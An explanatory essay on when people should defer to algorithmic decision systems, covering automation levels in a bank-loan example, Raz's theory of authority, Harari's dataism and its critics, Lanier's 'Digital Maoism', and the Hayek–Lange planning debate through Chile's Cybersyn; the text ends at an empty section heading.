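# Delegating important decisions to algorithmic systems: arguments for and against human deference

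## What it means to defer to an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into a result. Computers now run algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, who goes home before trial and how many hours of care an old person receives. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) lists criminal justice, tax auditing, public health, social services, immigration and defence among the areas of government that now rely on machine learning and related techniques. The debate over these systems concerns both belief and power: when a person should accept a system's result over their own judgement, and who has the right to make that result binding on others.

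Suppose a nurse asks her bank for €8,000 to buy a used car. The bank's program estimates how likely she is to repay, based on her income, debts and payment history, and the estimate is low. How much the estimate matters depends on which of roughly five levels of authority the bank has given the program.

1. Information: a loan officer sees the figure next to the nurse's payslips and makes of it what she likes.
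2. Advice: the screen also shows a recommendation to decline, but nothing happens until the officer chooses.
3. A default that a human can change: the refusal goes out at the end of the day unless the officer steps in.
4. A decision with appeal: the program refuses the application at once, and the nurse can ask for a person to look at it again.
5. A final decision: the program refuses, and nobody at the bank has the power to change the result.

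The estimate is the same at every level, but the effect of doing nothing changes between levels two and three. If the officer is distracted, the nurse is kept waiting at level two but refused at level three. At level four, it is up to the nurse to find out that she can appeal and then find the time to do it. The European Parliament's summary of the EU directive on consumer credit describes a right of this kind, which lets consumers obtain human intervention from the lender when the credit check involves automated processing.

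Engineers have drawn ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) by the user's remaining role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their scale has no level for appeal, since it describes only the user and the machine. In the loan case the user is the bank, and the nurse never touches the program. But their point that a system's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, also applies to the loan case, since a bank can keep an excellent program at level one or put a crude one at level five.

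Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking automation on a single scale, because it leads designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. Surgical robots are one of his counterexamples, since the machine does a great deal and this lets the surgeon make finer cuts. The five levels above partly avoid this problem because they measure only who makes the final decision, so a bank could automate every calculation and still leave its officer free to decide.

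The level of deference on paper may differ from the level in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A program that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. For example, an officer with ninety files to clear before five o'clock may have the power to change the program's results but use it only twice a year. That would be a reason to look closer, though it would not prove much on its own, since she might simply agree with a good program.

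### Deference, delegation and override

Deferring to an algorithmic system means adopting its judgement in place of one's own because the judgement comes from that system. A loan officer who would have lent the money but refuses because of the program's figure has deferred, whereas one who checks the payslips, reaches her own view and then finds that the program agrees has not.

Delegation means giving a system the power to make a decision, with or without a human who can change the result. The bank delegates, whereas deference is the officer's attitude toward the system, and either can occur without the other. An officer may defer at level one, where the bank has delegated nothing. A bank may delegate everything at level five because the program is cheaper, even if it believes the program is a slightly worse judge than its staff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero,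 2026) uses a broader definition, in which delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability. The narrower one seems safer here because people disagree so much about whether responsibility can pass to a machine at all.

Override is a human's power to replace a system's result with a different decision. At level three the officer has this power from the start, while at level four somebody at the bank uses it only after the nurse asks. Its value depends heavily on when it is used. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for tasks whose effects nobody can undo, such as executing a trade, than for drafting an email. The same distinction applies to decisions about people, since a bank can approve a loan a month after refusing it, but a court cannot give back a month spent in jail.

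All of this could apply to one program in one branch. A system is centralised when one body runs it and it decides for many people. If forty branches have forty loan officers, one officer's prejudice against people on night shifts affects only one branch, and the nurse can try the next town. A single program makes the same mistake in every branch, although once somebody finds the mistake, it can be corrected everywhere at once. Lazar suggests measuring power over people by its degree (how strongly it affects a person), its scope (how much of that person's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people it reaches). Small effects on many people can add up. Someone who could shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a percent might decide the election. Some of the effects of centralisation can also occur without a central body, in what is called a monoculture,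 where separate organisations make the same errors because they all rely on the same system.

### Being right and having the right to decide

An epistemic authority is a source that is more likely than you to be right about a question. A practical authority is a person or body entitled to decide for others, whether or not it knows best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates the first with a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe it, and the second with a speed limit, which gives drivers a duty to obey it. A speed limit binds even a racing driver who knows better than the legislature what speed is safe, and a doctor who is right about a tumour still needs the patient's consent to operate.

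Epistemic authority is relative to a particular person, field, time and goal, on the definition adopted by Lange (2025) in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. So the bank's program might be an authority for a trainee but not for an officer with thirty years' experience, or on salaried applicants but not on farmers. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that it cannot, because real expertise involves understanding and accurate prediction is not enough. Majszak and Sartori (2026), replying to a different critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. That reply looks correct on the definition used here, which depends only on who is more likely to be right, and the remaining work is to check the system's record.

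Being right more often does not obviously entitle anyone to obedience. In 1986 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the best-known account of how the two might be connected, which he called the "normal justification" of authority. Roughly, one person has authority over another if the second would probably follow the reasons that already apply to her better by accepting the first person's directives than by acting on her own view of those reasons. For example, a hiker who wants to get off a mountain before dark and cannot read the terrain does better to follow a guide than her own sense of the way, and the guide's directions serve her own reasons for getting down. Such authority is limited to particular matters and people. The guide has it over this hiker on the mountain but not elsewhere, and perhaps would not have it over another guide. It also does not always require superior knowledge.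 Raz thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, if not the main one. Choosing which side of the road people drive on takes no expertise, for instance, but everyone does better by following the choice.

Raz added that an authority's directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons (preemption), whereas ordinary advice only adds another reason to consider. If a manager tells an employee to do the stocktaking on Monday, the directive replaces the employee's opinion that Tuesday would be more efficient. She can still take into account that the ladder is broken, because the manager's authority does not extend to questions of danger.

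The usual argument for following the guide, rather than just giving the guide's opinion a great deal of weight, is based on track records. Lange sets it out for the case of belief. Suppose the path forks 100 times. The guide picks the right branch at 90 forks, the hiker alone would pick it at 70, and their errors are independent. On average, both are right at 63 forks and both are wrong at 3. They disagree at the other 34, where the guide is right 27 times and the hiker 7. If the hiker always follows the guide, she gets 90 forks right. If she goes her own way at half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 80. Departing from the guide helps only if she is right more than half the time when she does so, so she needs some way of spotting the guide's mistakes. Much of the debate over preemption is about how often people have one.

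Critics reply that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of the case in front of you, and that nobody can know when to break a rule without doing the thinking the rule was supposed to save. Raz answered that people should look only for clear exceptions and otherwise follow the rule. A bank could give its loan officers almost the same instruction. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has since defended a form of authority over belief, which McMyler (2014) describes in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* as parallel to authority over action. Authority over belief is at issue when a diagnostic program outperforms a doctor.

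Raz's test has trouble with some cases, such as Stephen Darwall's example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The adviser seems to pass the test, yet cannot demand obedience, and the client does not have to answer to the adviser for ignoring the advice. Raz could reply that a duty to follow someone need not give that person a right to rule. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, rejects the test both as a reason for individuals to accept an authority and as an account of when a state is legitimate. Raz himself made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he does, but it could still be better that he choose them himself.

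People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, a condition that Placani makes the centre of her criticism in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Forming such beliefs would be difficult with a system whose record nobody publishes.

For the bank's program, the test mostly concerns the loan officer. Her job is to lend to people who will repay, so she has a reason to follow the program if it identifies them better than she can. The refusal determines what the nurse gets, but it does not help her act on her own reasons. The bank may turn her down, within the law, because the money is the bank's to lend, not because the program is accurate. A court or a ministry cannot appeal to ownership and needs a public mandate, so when a government such as Albania's names an AI minister for public contracts, it immediately raises the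 question of who may rule.

### How the systems reach a result

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as refusing a loan if monthly debt payments exceed 40 percent of income and otherwise going to the next rule. For a statistical score, an analyst supplies records of thousands of past loans, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not. In an invented example, the score starts at −3, adds twice the ratio of debt to income, and adds 0.7 for each missed payment. An applicant with a ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments gets −3 + 1 + 1.4 = −0.6, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^0.6), converts into a 35 percent chance of failing to repay. The formula doesn't set a cut-off, so someone at the bank has to decide whether 35 percent is too high. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots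 such as ChatGPT, typically has billions of weights. Developers first adjust these so that the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, then train it further towards answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Given the nurse's file and a question, the model builds its answer fragment by fragment, usually with some randomness, so the same file can get different answers on different days. It can also write out reasons, but it generates them by the same process, and they may not match what produced the answer.

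Lazar warns against making too much of these differences, since all three raise many of the same ethical and political problems. But the differences do affect what an outsider can check. Anyone with access can read a rule or recompute a simple score, while working out from billions of weights why a model gave a particular answer is still largely a research problem.

### The recurring arguments

The case for deference usually draws on four considerations.

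- Accuracy: on some questions a system gives the right answer more often than the people who would otherwise decide.
- Consistency: two people with the same facts should get the same result, whichever official is on duty and however tired that official is.
- Speed and cost: a computer can get through in minutes a pile of files that would occupy an office for weeks.
- Resistance to bribery: a program has no use for cash and no relatives to favour, whatever may be true of the people who run it.

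Six considerations come up on the other side.

- Target mismatch: what a system predicts or optimises may differ from what the decision ought to serve.
- Opacity: the people a decision affects, and sometimes the staff who issue it, cannot find out why it came out as it did.
- Missing accountability: when a result does harm, the supplier, the agency and the official can each point to one of the others.
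- Lack of legitimacy: showing that a result was justified does not show that a body with the right to decide reached it by a proper procedure, a distinction that *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) develops.
- Loss of skill: people who stop making a judgement gradually lose the ability to make it, and with it the ability to notice when the machine is wrong.
- Concentration of power: whoever controls a widely used system gains a hold over everyone whose case passes through it.

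## Dataism and the claim that data should decide

Dataism is the doctrine that data processing is the supreme source of value and authority, so decisions should be made by whatever processes data best. This is about as general as an argument for deference can be, since it would apply to a person's loan, choice of spouse and government. The two writers who did most to popularize the term did not endorse the doctrine.

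In "The Philosophy of Data" (February 2013), *New York Times* columnist David Brooks used "data-ism" to describe three assumptions that seemed to be spreading as data became easier to collect: that people should measure everything they can, that data is a transparent lens which filters out emotion and ideology, and that it will let us do remarkable things such as foretell the future. Brooks was sceptical, but he credited data with exposing bad intuitions, such as the belief that extra advertising wins elections. An extra 1,000 television commercials in a county gave a candidate an advantage of only 0.19 percent. He also credited it with revealing patterns nobody had noticed, such as that confident people say "I" less often. He wrote only "We'll see" about whether data would improve decisions about the future. That April, his *What You'll Do Next* (2013) added that most advocates understand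 data as "a tool, not a worldview". *Data-ism and Data Mania, 2013 and 1971* (2013) compares his February column with a similar complaint from 1971 about officials who judge a man by how much computer storage his file takes up.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the word as the name of a creed in his book *Homo Deus* (2016). According to *The Religion of Data*, an excerpt from the book, Dataists believe that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value is its contribution to data processing. Harari traces the creed to biologists since Darwin, who have come to see organisms as biochemical algorithms, and to computer scientists since Turing, who have built better and better electronic ones. Dataists conclude that the same mathematics applies to both kinds of algorithm, and that scholars can study *King Lear* and the flu virus with the same tools because both are patterns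 of data. People used to distil data into information, information into knowledge and knowledge into wisdom. Dataists think there is now too much data for people to manage even the first step, so machines should do the work. Another extract, *‘Homo sapiens is an obsolete algorithm’*, treats history as data processing, with humanity as one large processor and individuals as its chips.

### What Harari predicts, describes and criticises

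Harari describes dataism as a creed that is already spreading, predicts only conditionally that it will win, and criticises it mostly by asking questions. He often writes in the dataists' voice, so readers can easily mistake him for one.

Harari asserts his description of dataism more firmly than the rest of his account, but he overstates how widely scientists accept it. He writes that dataism has "already conquered most of the scientific establishment" and that the idea of organisms as algorithms is "current scientific dogma". Many biologists use computational models without believing that organisms are nothing more than computations.

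Harari sounds more certain of his predictions on some occasions than on others. In the abstract for a Cambridge talk, *The Rise of Data Religion*, he concludes that authority will shift to algorithms and that elections and free markets will become as obsolete as rain dances. Yet in *Homo Deus* he calls his scenarios possibilities rather than prophecies, as Thornhill (2016) notes in *Planet of the apps*. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2018) found this confusing, because Harari writes that the war against death "seems to be inevitable" and also that he is only offering a way to discuss present choices. The book's last question is what will happen when algorithms know us better than we know ourselves. The reviewer would have asked whether we want to live in such a society. The complaint seems fair, because people can only prepare for an inevitable future, not argue about whether to choose it.

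Harari said in Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’* that he was not calling dataism good. He thought there was a good chance that the supreme authority of algorithms would be "just a myth", but that people would believe in it anyway. *Homo Deus* closes by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms and whether intelligence is worth more than consciousness.

### The argument in four steps

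The dataist argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Organisms, including people, are algorithms.
2. An algorithm's worth lies in how well it processes data.
3. Given enough data and computing power, external systems will come to know us better than we know ourselves.
4. Therefore authority over our decisions will pass to those systems, or should.

The last line contains a prediction (authority will pass) and a moral conclusion (it should). The prediction hardly depends on steps 1 and 2, but the moral conclusion requires step 2 or something like it.

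Harari argues that if organisms are algorithms, there is no reason to think they can do anything a machine could never match, since a calculation is equally valid in carbon and in silicon. Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* (2026), written from a Christian standpoint, rejects the premise and concludes that AI will never think as humans do or be genuinely creative. Harari gives a counterexample to the claim about creativity in *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), where he says that Google's AlphaGo beat the world Go champion in 2016 by inventing a new way to play.

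Much of this dispute is irrelevant, because something can be predicted without being an algorithm. Tide tables work even though the sea is not carrying out a calculation. A lender can predict a borrower's behavior as long as people with similar records tend to behave in similar ways.

**Worth lies in processing data.** Harari's dataists value a human experience for the job it does, so it loses its value once a program does that job better. They compare humanity to the horse, which people replaced with the car rather than upgrading. The comparison works for horses because a car got their owners where they wanted to go faster, but it is unclear who the owner would be if humanity is the horse. One process is better than another only for some purpose, which step 2 does not specify and biology cannot supply. The review in Public Discourse similarly argues that dataist values may be consistent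 with science but do not follow from it.

Another question is whether intelligence without experience can ground value. The separation of intelligence from consciousness is the central idea of *Homo Deus*, according to History News Network's review, *Yuval Noah Harari’s new book, "Homo Deus"*. If programs replaced both the poets and the readers, and nobody was left who could feel anything, it is hard to see what would be good about the poems. The dataist answers that experience is itself just an "outdated biochemical algorithm", but this assumes step 2, which is the claim in dispute. A better answer is that a patient does not care whether the program that found her tumour has feelings. A system can therefore deserve deference without being conscious, though its diagnosis is still valuable because of what happens to the patient, who is conscious.

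**External systems will know us better.** Most of Harari's examples come from a 2017 talk at the Carnegie Council, *Homo Deus* (Harari and Myers, 2017). Amazon recommends books based on what a customer and millions of others have liked. Its Kindle reader records which pages someone reads quickly and where they give up. It could also detect when they laugh, using face recognition, and measure the effect of each sentence, using sensors in the body. Amazon might then advise them on what to study, whom to date and how to vote. Harari says its advice would not have to be perfect, only better than the average human's judgment, and that people make terrible mistakes about all three.

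But an epistemic authority has to judge better than the particular person who defers to it, not the average human. Google Maps, another of his examples, meets this standard. A driver follows her instinct into a traffic jam, follows the phone the next day and arrives on time, and after a few months has good reason to trust it. She also chose the destination herself. Marriage can't be tested this way because nobody finds out how life with the other suitor would have gone. Even records on millions of couples would show only how people fared with the partners they chose, not with the ones they turned down.

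*Homo Deus* also relies on a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell of about 86,000 Facebook users. With ten of a person's "likes", a computer model judged their personality better than a colleague did, and with 300 it did better than a husband or wife. However, the study measured accuracy mainly against the person's own answers to a questionnaire, and a test that treats those answers as the truth can't show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves. The researchers did find that the model predicted some life outcomes better than people's self-ratings did. That comes closer to what step 3 claims, but only for those outcomes.

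In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, the media scholar José van Dijck (2014) describes dataism as a widespread secular belief that rests on trust in both the objectivity of numbers and the companies and agencies that handle them. She questions that objectivity, because people select and label data for a purpose, and a pattern appears only to someone who has asked a question. In one of her examples, researchers followed people who had typed "home mortgage" into a search engine. These people were searching for insurance and taxes six weeks later, for furniture after three months, and for pools and patio accessories after six months. The pattern answers a question an advertiser would ask, namely what new homeowners buy and when. The sample may also be unrepresentative. Researchers were treating Twitter as a substitute for opinion polls when 15 percent of American adults online used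 it.

A defender of data can reply that human judgement is also selective. A loan officer remembers the borrowers who shouted at her, and nobody can audit her memory, whereas analysts can at least check a dataset for missing groups. This reply has some merit, because van Dijck's argument defeats Brooks's second assumption, that data is a transparent lens, but doesn't show that intuition does better. One of Brooks's own examples supports van Dijck. As proof that data corrects intuition, he cited a famous study which found that basketball players do not have "hot" streaks. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a subtle bias in the study's method, and when they corrected for it, the same data provided evidence that hot streaks exist.

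Her point about manipulation is harder to answer. The platforms that predict what people will do also influence it. If Amazon predicts that a customer will buy a book and puts it at the top of the screen, the prediction may come true only because of that placement. In the Harari and Myers transcript, Harari applies this to politics, saying that Facebook could in principle decide an American election because it knows which swing-state voters are undecided and what might sway each of them.

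**Authority will pass to the systems.** This prediction could come true even if step 3 is false, as Harari's remark about a myth implies, because people can defer to a system that knows less than they think it does. He expects health to persuade them, and told Noema that most people will give up their privacy for constant monitoring that catches cancer in its first cells. He estimates that the dataist revolution will probably take a few decades, "if not a century or ...". Some of this shift has already happened, with lenders relying on scores and people asking chatbots how to live. But elections continue, and a person who follows Google Maps everywhere still chooses the destination.

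### Whether authority should pass

Suppose a system predicts with 99 percent accuracy that a smoker will buy cigarettes on the way home. If she is wondering whether she should quit, a prediction of what she will do doesn't answer her question. Similarly, an election would still be necessary even if a program could forecast every ballot correctly, since voting is also how people authorise and remove governments.

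The dataist can make a much stronger argument by proposing that systems predict results instead of choices. Harari complains that people regret their decisions ten years later, so a system might recommend the degree its user is least likely to regret. As an example that has already happened, Harari (2016), in *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, gives the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test in 2013 that she carried a dangerous mutation. She felt well but had surgery because of the risk the test revealed. But the test gave her only a probability, and she decided how much risk she could live with and what she would give up to reduce it. Likewise, somebody has to decide that regret is the right measure of a degree. People get used to the lives they have, and a system that minimised regret might steer everyone towards undemanding courses. A good prediction is nearly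 all that a person needs when the goal is settled, as it is for a driver, but it contributes much less when the person is still deciding what the goal should be.

Harari's other argument for the moral conclusion concerns humanism, which he describes as the belief that human feelings and free choices are the highest source of authority. In a passage published by Luckbox as *A Future Without Free Will*, he writes that liberals were right to tell people to follow their hearts rather than a priest or a party official, because no outsider could see inside them. He thinks that once algorithms can give better advice than feelings, "free will" will probably look like a myth and liberalism may lose its practical advantages.

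Humanists can reply that their view is a moral commitment, which a discovery in biology cannot refute. Even if neuroscientists showed that every choice has a chemical cause, it would still be wrong to marry someone off against her will. This seems correct, but some claims made in humanism's name are factual. One is that each person is the best judge of her own interests, which data could show to be false about pensions or diets. Such evidence could not refute the moral claim that she is entitled to run her own life even when she runs it badly, or Raz's exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Brooks had a related concern, that people who replace stories about causes with correlations will find it harder to think about personal responsibility.

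### The hive mind and the bottleneck

Dataism depends on the belief that a crowd's data becomes wisdom once one system has combined it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked that belief ten years before *Homo Deus*, in *Digital Maoism*, an essay for the online magazine *Edge* (Lanier, 2006). The essay begins with his own Wikipedia entry, which called him a film director although he had made only one short film. Whenever someone corrected the entry, the description returned within a day.

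Lanier objected less to Wikipedia than to the way people had come to regard it. He saw the return of an old idea, distinct from representative democracy, that the collective is all-wise and that its influence should pass through a single bottleneck. Extremists of the right and the left had imposed this idea before, with dreadful consequences, and he thought it no less dangerous when it came from technologists he liked. Companies were racing to build the site that summarised all the others, and he tested one called popurls, which collected the choices of other sites that collected links. In the last days of May 2006, it missed news of an experimental treatment that might prevent nerve damage in diabetics. It reported a student's world record for eating ice cream and gave little prominence to a serious earthquake in Java. The sites it drew from used algorithms to select what appeared, and no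 person took responsibility for the selection.

Lanier also thought organisations liked the idea because no individual has to take a risk if the collective is right, and employees afraid of saying the wrong thing can hide behind the group's result. Clients who used to ask for his opinion now paid him the same money to fill in surveys and adjust the wording of collective essays. The results lost nuance and tended to repeat the organisation's official beliefs. He saw something similar in people's attitude to AI, where they lower their standards to make the machine seem clever, as they did with the animated paper clip in Microsoft's software.

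Lanier accepted that collectives can be smart. If students guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, the average is usually very close. A market often finds a better price than an official would, which was also part of Friedrich Hayek's case against planned economies. But a crowd that designs a product gets design by committee, and Lanier wrote that John Lennon would not have reached the final of *American Idol*. He argued that a collective is more likely to be smart when it does not define its own questions, when its answers can be judged by a simple result such as a single number, and when individuals control the quality of the information it receives. If any of these conditions is missing, the collective becomes "unreliable or worse".

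Collective systems can also act too quickly or too slowly. A tax code run as a wiki would change constantly, which elections and courts prevent by slowing the process down. Markets would eventually deal with global warming, through insurance prices for instance, but politicians have to act sooner. Lanier wanted people to treat the hive mind as a tool and to keep individuals in the process who ask the questions and take responsibility for the results.

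A credit score does fairly well by these standards. The bank asks the question, borrowers either repay or don't, and the score meets the remaining condition if someone checks the records. Advice on how to live fails the second condition because no single number shows whether the advice was good.

*Edge* published thirteen replies alongside Lanier's essay. Several respondents said he had misunderstood Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, its co-founder, denied having any faith in collectives and said that individuals write the articles using their own judgement. Larry Sanger, the other co-founder, rejected the idea that an averaged view beats an expert's, and admired the project for organising a huge amount of labour. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg pointed to the "talk" pages, where readers can watch editors argue over an article. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected to the comparison with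 Mao, arguing that voluntary cooperation over a network is the opposite of Maoism. Howard Rheingold made the same distinction between collective action, which people freely join, and collectivism, which requires coercion and central control. Kevin Kelly, whose phrase "hive mind" Lanier had borrowed, partly agreed with him. Kelly said the hive takes us further than seems possible but never all the way, so people add design and control from the top.

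In one of the fuller replies, *Response to Jaron Lanier’s Digital Maoism*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2006) agreed that faith in the collective is as unpredictable as blind faith in God or a dictator. But he thought that Wikipedia, rather than overthrowing an elite, had replaced academics with people who have an internet connection, technical skill and enough free time to write an encyclopedia unpaid. He added that some members of online communities earn their status, often by fairer means than universities use. He blamed consumer capitalism for *American Idol* and thought that the web favours links over original work because its inventors built it to link scientific papers. He saw the real value of a collective in connecting strangers, such as people with apparently unique symptoms who had found each other online and helped to identify new subtypes of disease.

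The replies are convincing about Wikipedia, which Lanier had said was not his main target. They are less convincing against his point about the bottleneck. Anyone can join the public arguments among Wikipedia's editors, but a borrower can't join the argument over her credit score, and she never agreed, in Rheingold's sense, to take part. Rushkoff's point about elites strengthens this worry, since someone always chooses the inputs and the ranking, and an automated result makes that person harder to identify.

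### Harari's turn towards institutions that correct themselves

Harari moved in a similar direction. In 2018, two years after *Homo Deus*, he warned in *The Atlantic* that AI could wipe out many of democracy's practical advantages and concentrate power in a small elite (Harari, 2018). In his book *Nexus*, published in September 2024, he argues that much information does not represent reality at all and serves to tie people together, so more of it does not necessarily bring anyone closer to the truth. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* describes his target as the "naive view" that more and better information is the cure for error, which is close to what a dataist believes.

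In *Nexus*, Harari judges institutions by whether they can find and fix their mistakes. Kirkus Reviews notes his contrast between the US constitution, which can be amended, and a holy book, which believers who think it infallible cannot revise. In the Australian Book Review's summary, scientists repeat each other's experiments and voters remove governments, whereas totalitarian rulers put order ahead of admitting errors. Harari ends by urging readers to give up "fantasies of infallibility" and do the dull work of building institutions that correct themselves, in a passage quoted by the California Review of Books. This is a higher standard for deference than that of *Homo Deus*, in which an algorithm gains authority by being right more often than people. By the standard of *Nexus*, a system that is right 95 percent of the time could still be a bad authority if nobody can find its errors.

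His statements in 2026 are more urgent. He now says that AI is an agent and not a tool, because a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, but an armed drone might. In El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he suggests that we may have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. In an on-stage conversation in London in October, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that humans are still in control and could stay in control if they do not race to superintelligence. He also said that no being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Nexus*. Voters and company boards control far more capable specialists through elections, audits and the power to dismiss them. It is unknown whether such institutions would work across a much larger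 gap in ability, and the comparison with chickens cannot settle this because chickens have no such institutions.

Critics have challenged the remedy on several grounds. Johnson (2025), in *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, admires the history but denies that "alien intelligence", Harari's term for AI, needs self-correcting mechanisms. *AI futures* (2026) accepts more of the argument and applies it to whole countries, arguing that a society with many independent centres can keep AI in check, while a centralised one such as Russia or China is more likely to let AI run things. A company newsletter, Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, objects that every version of his proposal ends up with credentialed bodies deciding what is true on the public's behalf. This is partly right, since courts and scientific journals do rely on credentials, but it applies less well to elections.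 A dataist who wants one system to decide would also give the public even less of a say.

The objection about time seems more serious. *Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari's Nexus* agrees that self-correction is better than the alternative but finds Harari too optimistic about its speed, since some of the scientific corrections he cites took decades. A bank that took decades to find a fault in its program would meanwhile keep refusing the wrong people.

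## Running an economy from one centre: Chile's Cybersyn and the argument since Hayek

In a centrally planned economy, one body decides what every factory makes and where the output goes. This is one of the largest jobs anyone has proposed giving to a computer. Even before electronic computers existed, economists argued over whether anyone could do it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace the dispute to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that without private ownership of machines and materials there would be no real market prices for them, so a planner could not tell a good use from a wasteful one. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. The board would start with a guess, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and keep adjusting until supply matched demand.

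### Hayek's argument from knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind knows what everybody wants and what resources are available. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people who each have a little of it, and some of what they believe is contradictory. He granted that if one mind had all the facts, finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic.

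Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Some of this knowledge is unspoken, as when a baker feels that the dough is wrong but cannot say why. Hayek thought society could use such knowledge only by leaving the decision to the person who has it or by getting that person's active help.

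If the facts stayed the same, a planner could collect them once, but Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. For example, a supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in the same day. Statistics do not solve the problem, because totals combine things that differ in quality and location. A national figure for bricks is little use to a builder who needs 4,000 sound ones in Leeds by Thursday.

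So the "man on the spot" has to decide, but he also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that he can learn enough from prices. Suppose a mine floods and tin goes from €25 to €35 a kilo. A cannery that can switch to glass jars does so, while a solder maker with no good substitute pays more and carries on. The cannery's orders then push up the price of glass, and glass users start to economise too. Few of these people know about the flood, and they would do the same if the cause were a new use for tin. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network.

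Hayek's argument is about who has the facts, so it applies even to a cleverer planner. It does have limits, because a price reflects what buyers can afford as well as how much they need the tin, and it leaves out harm to third parties, such as smoke from the smelter. Hayek admitted that the adjustments people make to prices are probably never perfect, but he only had to show that they use more of the scattered knowledge than a central board could.

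### Oskar Lange's reply

In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Oskar Lange wrote that if he were answering his critics again, he would put the equations for supply and demand on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He had come to see the market as a pre-electronic computing device, and thought it a poor one in some respects because it works slowly, can swing between glut and shortage without settling, and makes somebody richer or poorer with every price change along the way.

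In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) consider whether computers could solve millions of planning equations. The task is easier than it sounds because most products need only a few direct inputs, so most of the entries in the equations are zero. This is a good answer to economists who had said that nobody could solve so many equations. But someone has to fill in the equations before a computer can solve them, and Hayek's objection was about that step. A computer can't find out that a cannery could use glass if its manager has never reported it.

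Oskar Lange wanted to keep some role for the market. He thought some problems would remain too large or too expensive for a computer, and that forecasts of what shoppers would buy would still need to be confirmed in real shops. He had more confidence in computers for long-term investment, where current prices are a bad guide because the investment itself changes what people want. His example was television, which nobody demanded until there was an industry to make the sets. A planner would make the political choice of an objective, such as the fastest growth in national income over some period, and the computer would work out the prices that fitted it.

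### How Cybersyn worked

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to run them. It divided the posts of "interventor", the state's manager in each firm, among the parties in its coalition, and some of the appointees were incompetent or corrupt. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, to the management of companies. They built Project Cybersyn, which the historian Eden Medina (2006) describes in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* as an early computer network for regulating the state's growing share of industry.

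The network consisted mostly of telex machines, which send typed messages over a line. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the national computer centre had four mainframes and offered Beer time on one. But the team found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and never installed, and used them to connect the factories to Santiago. Beer wrote of real-time control in his early reports, though in practice each firm could send its figures only once a day.

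The statistical software was called Cyberstride. Engineers visited each plant, chose about five measures, such as the raw materials used or the share of workers absent, and set a normal range for each. The program discarded figures inside the range and flagged those outside it. It also used Bayesian forecasting, which revises a probability as each new figure arrives, to estimate whether an unusual figure was a blip or the start of a trend. By May 1973 the system covered more than 100 enterprises, about 27 percent of the nationalised sector.

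The other two parts never came into regular use. A simulator called CHECO would have let officials test a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it, but it remained an experiment. The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, screens on the walls and large buttons instead of keyboards, partly because Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type. The team finished a prototype with very limited functions in late 1972.

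### Passing a problem upwards

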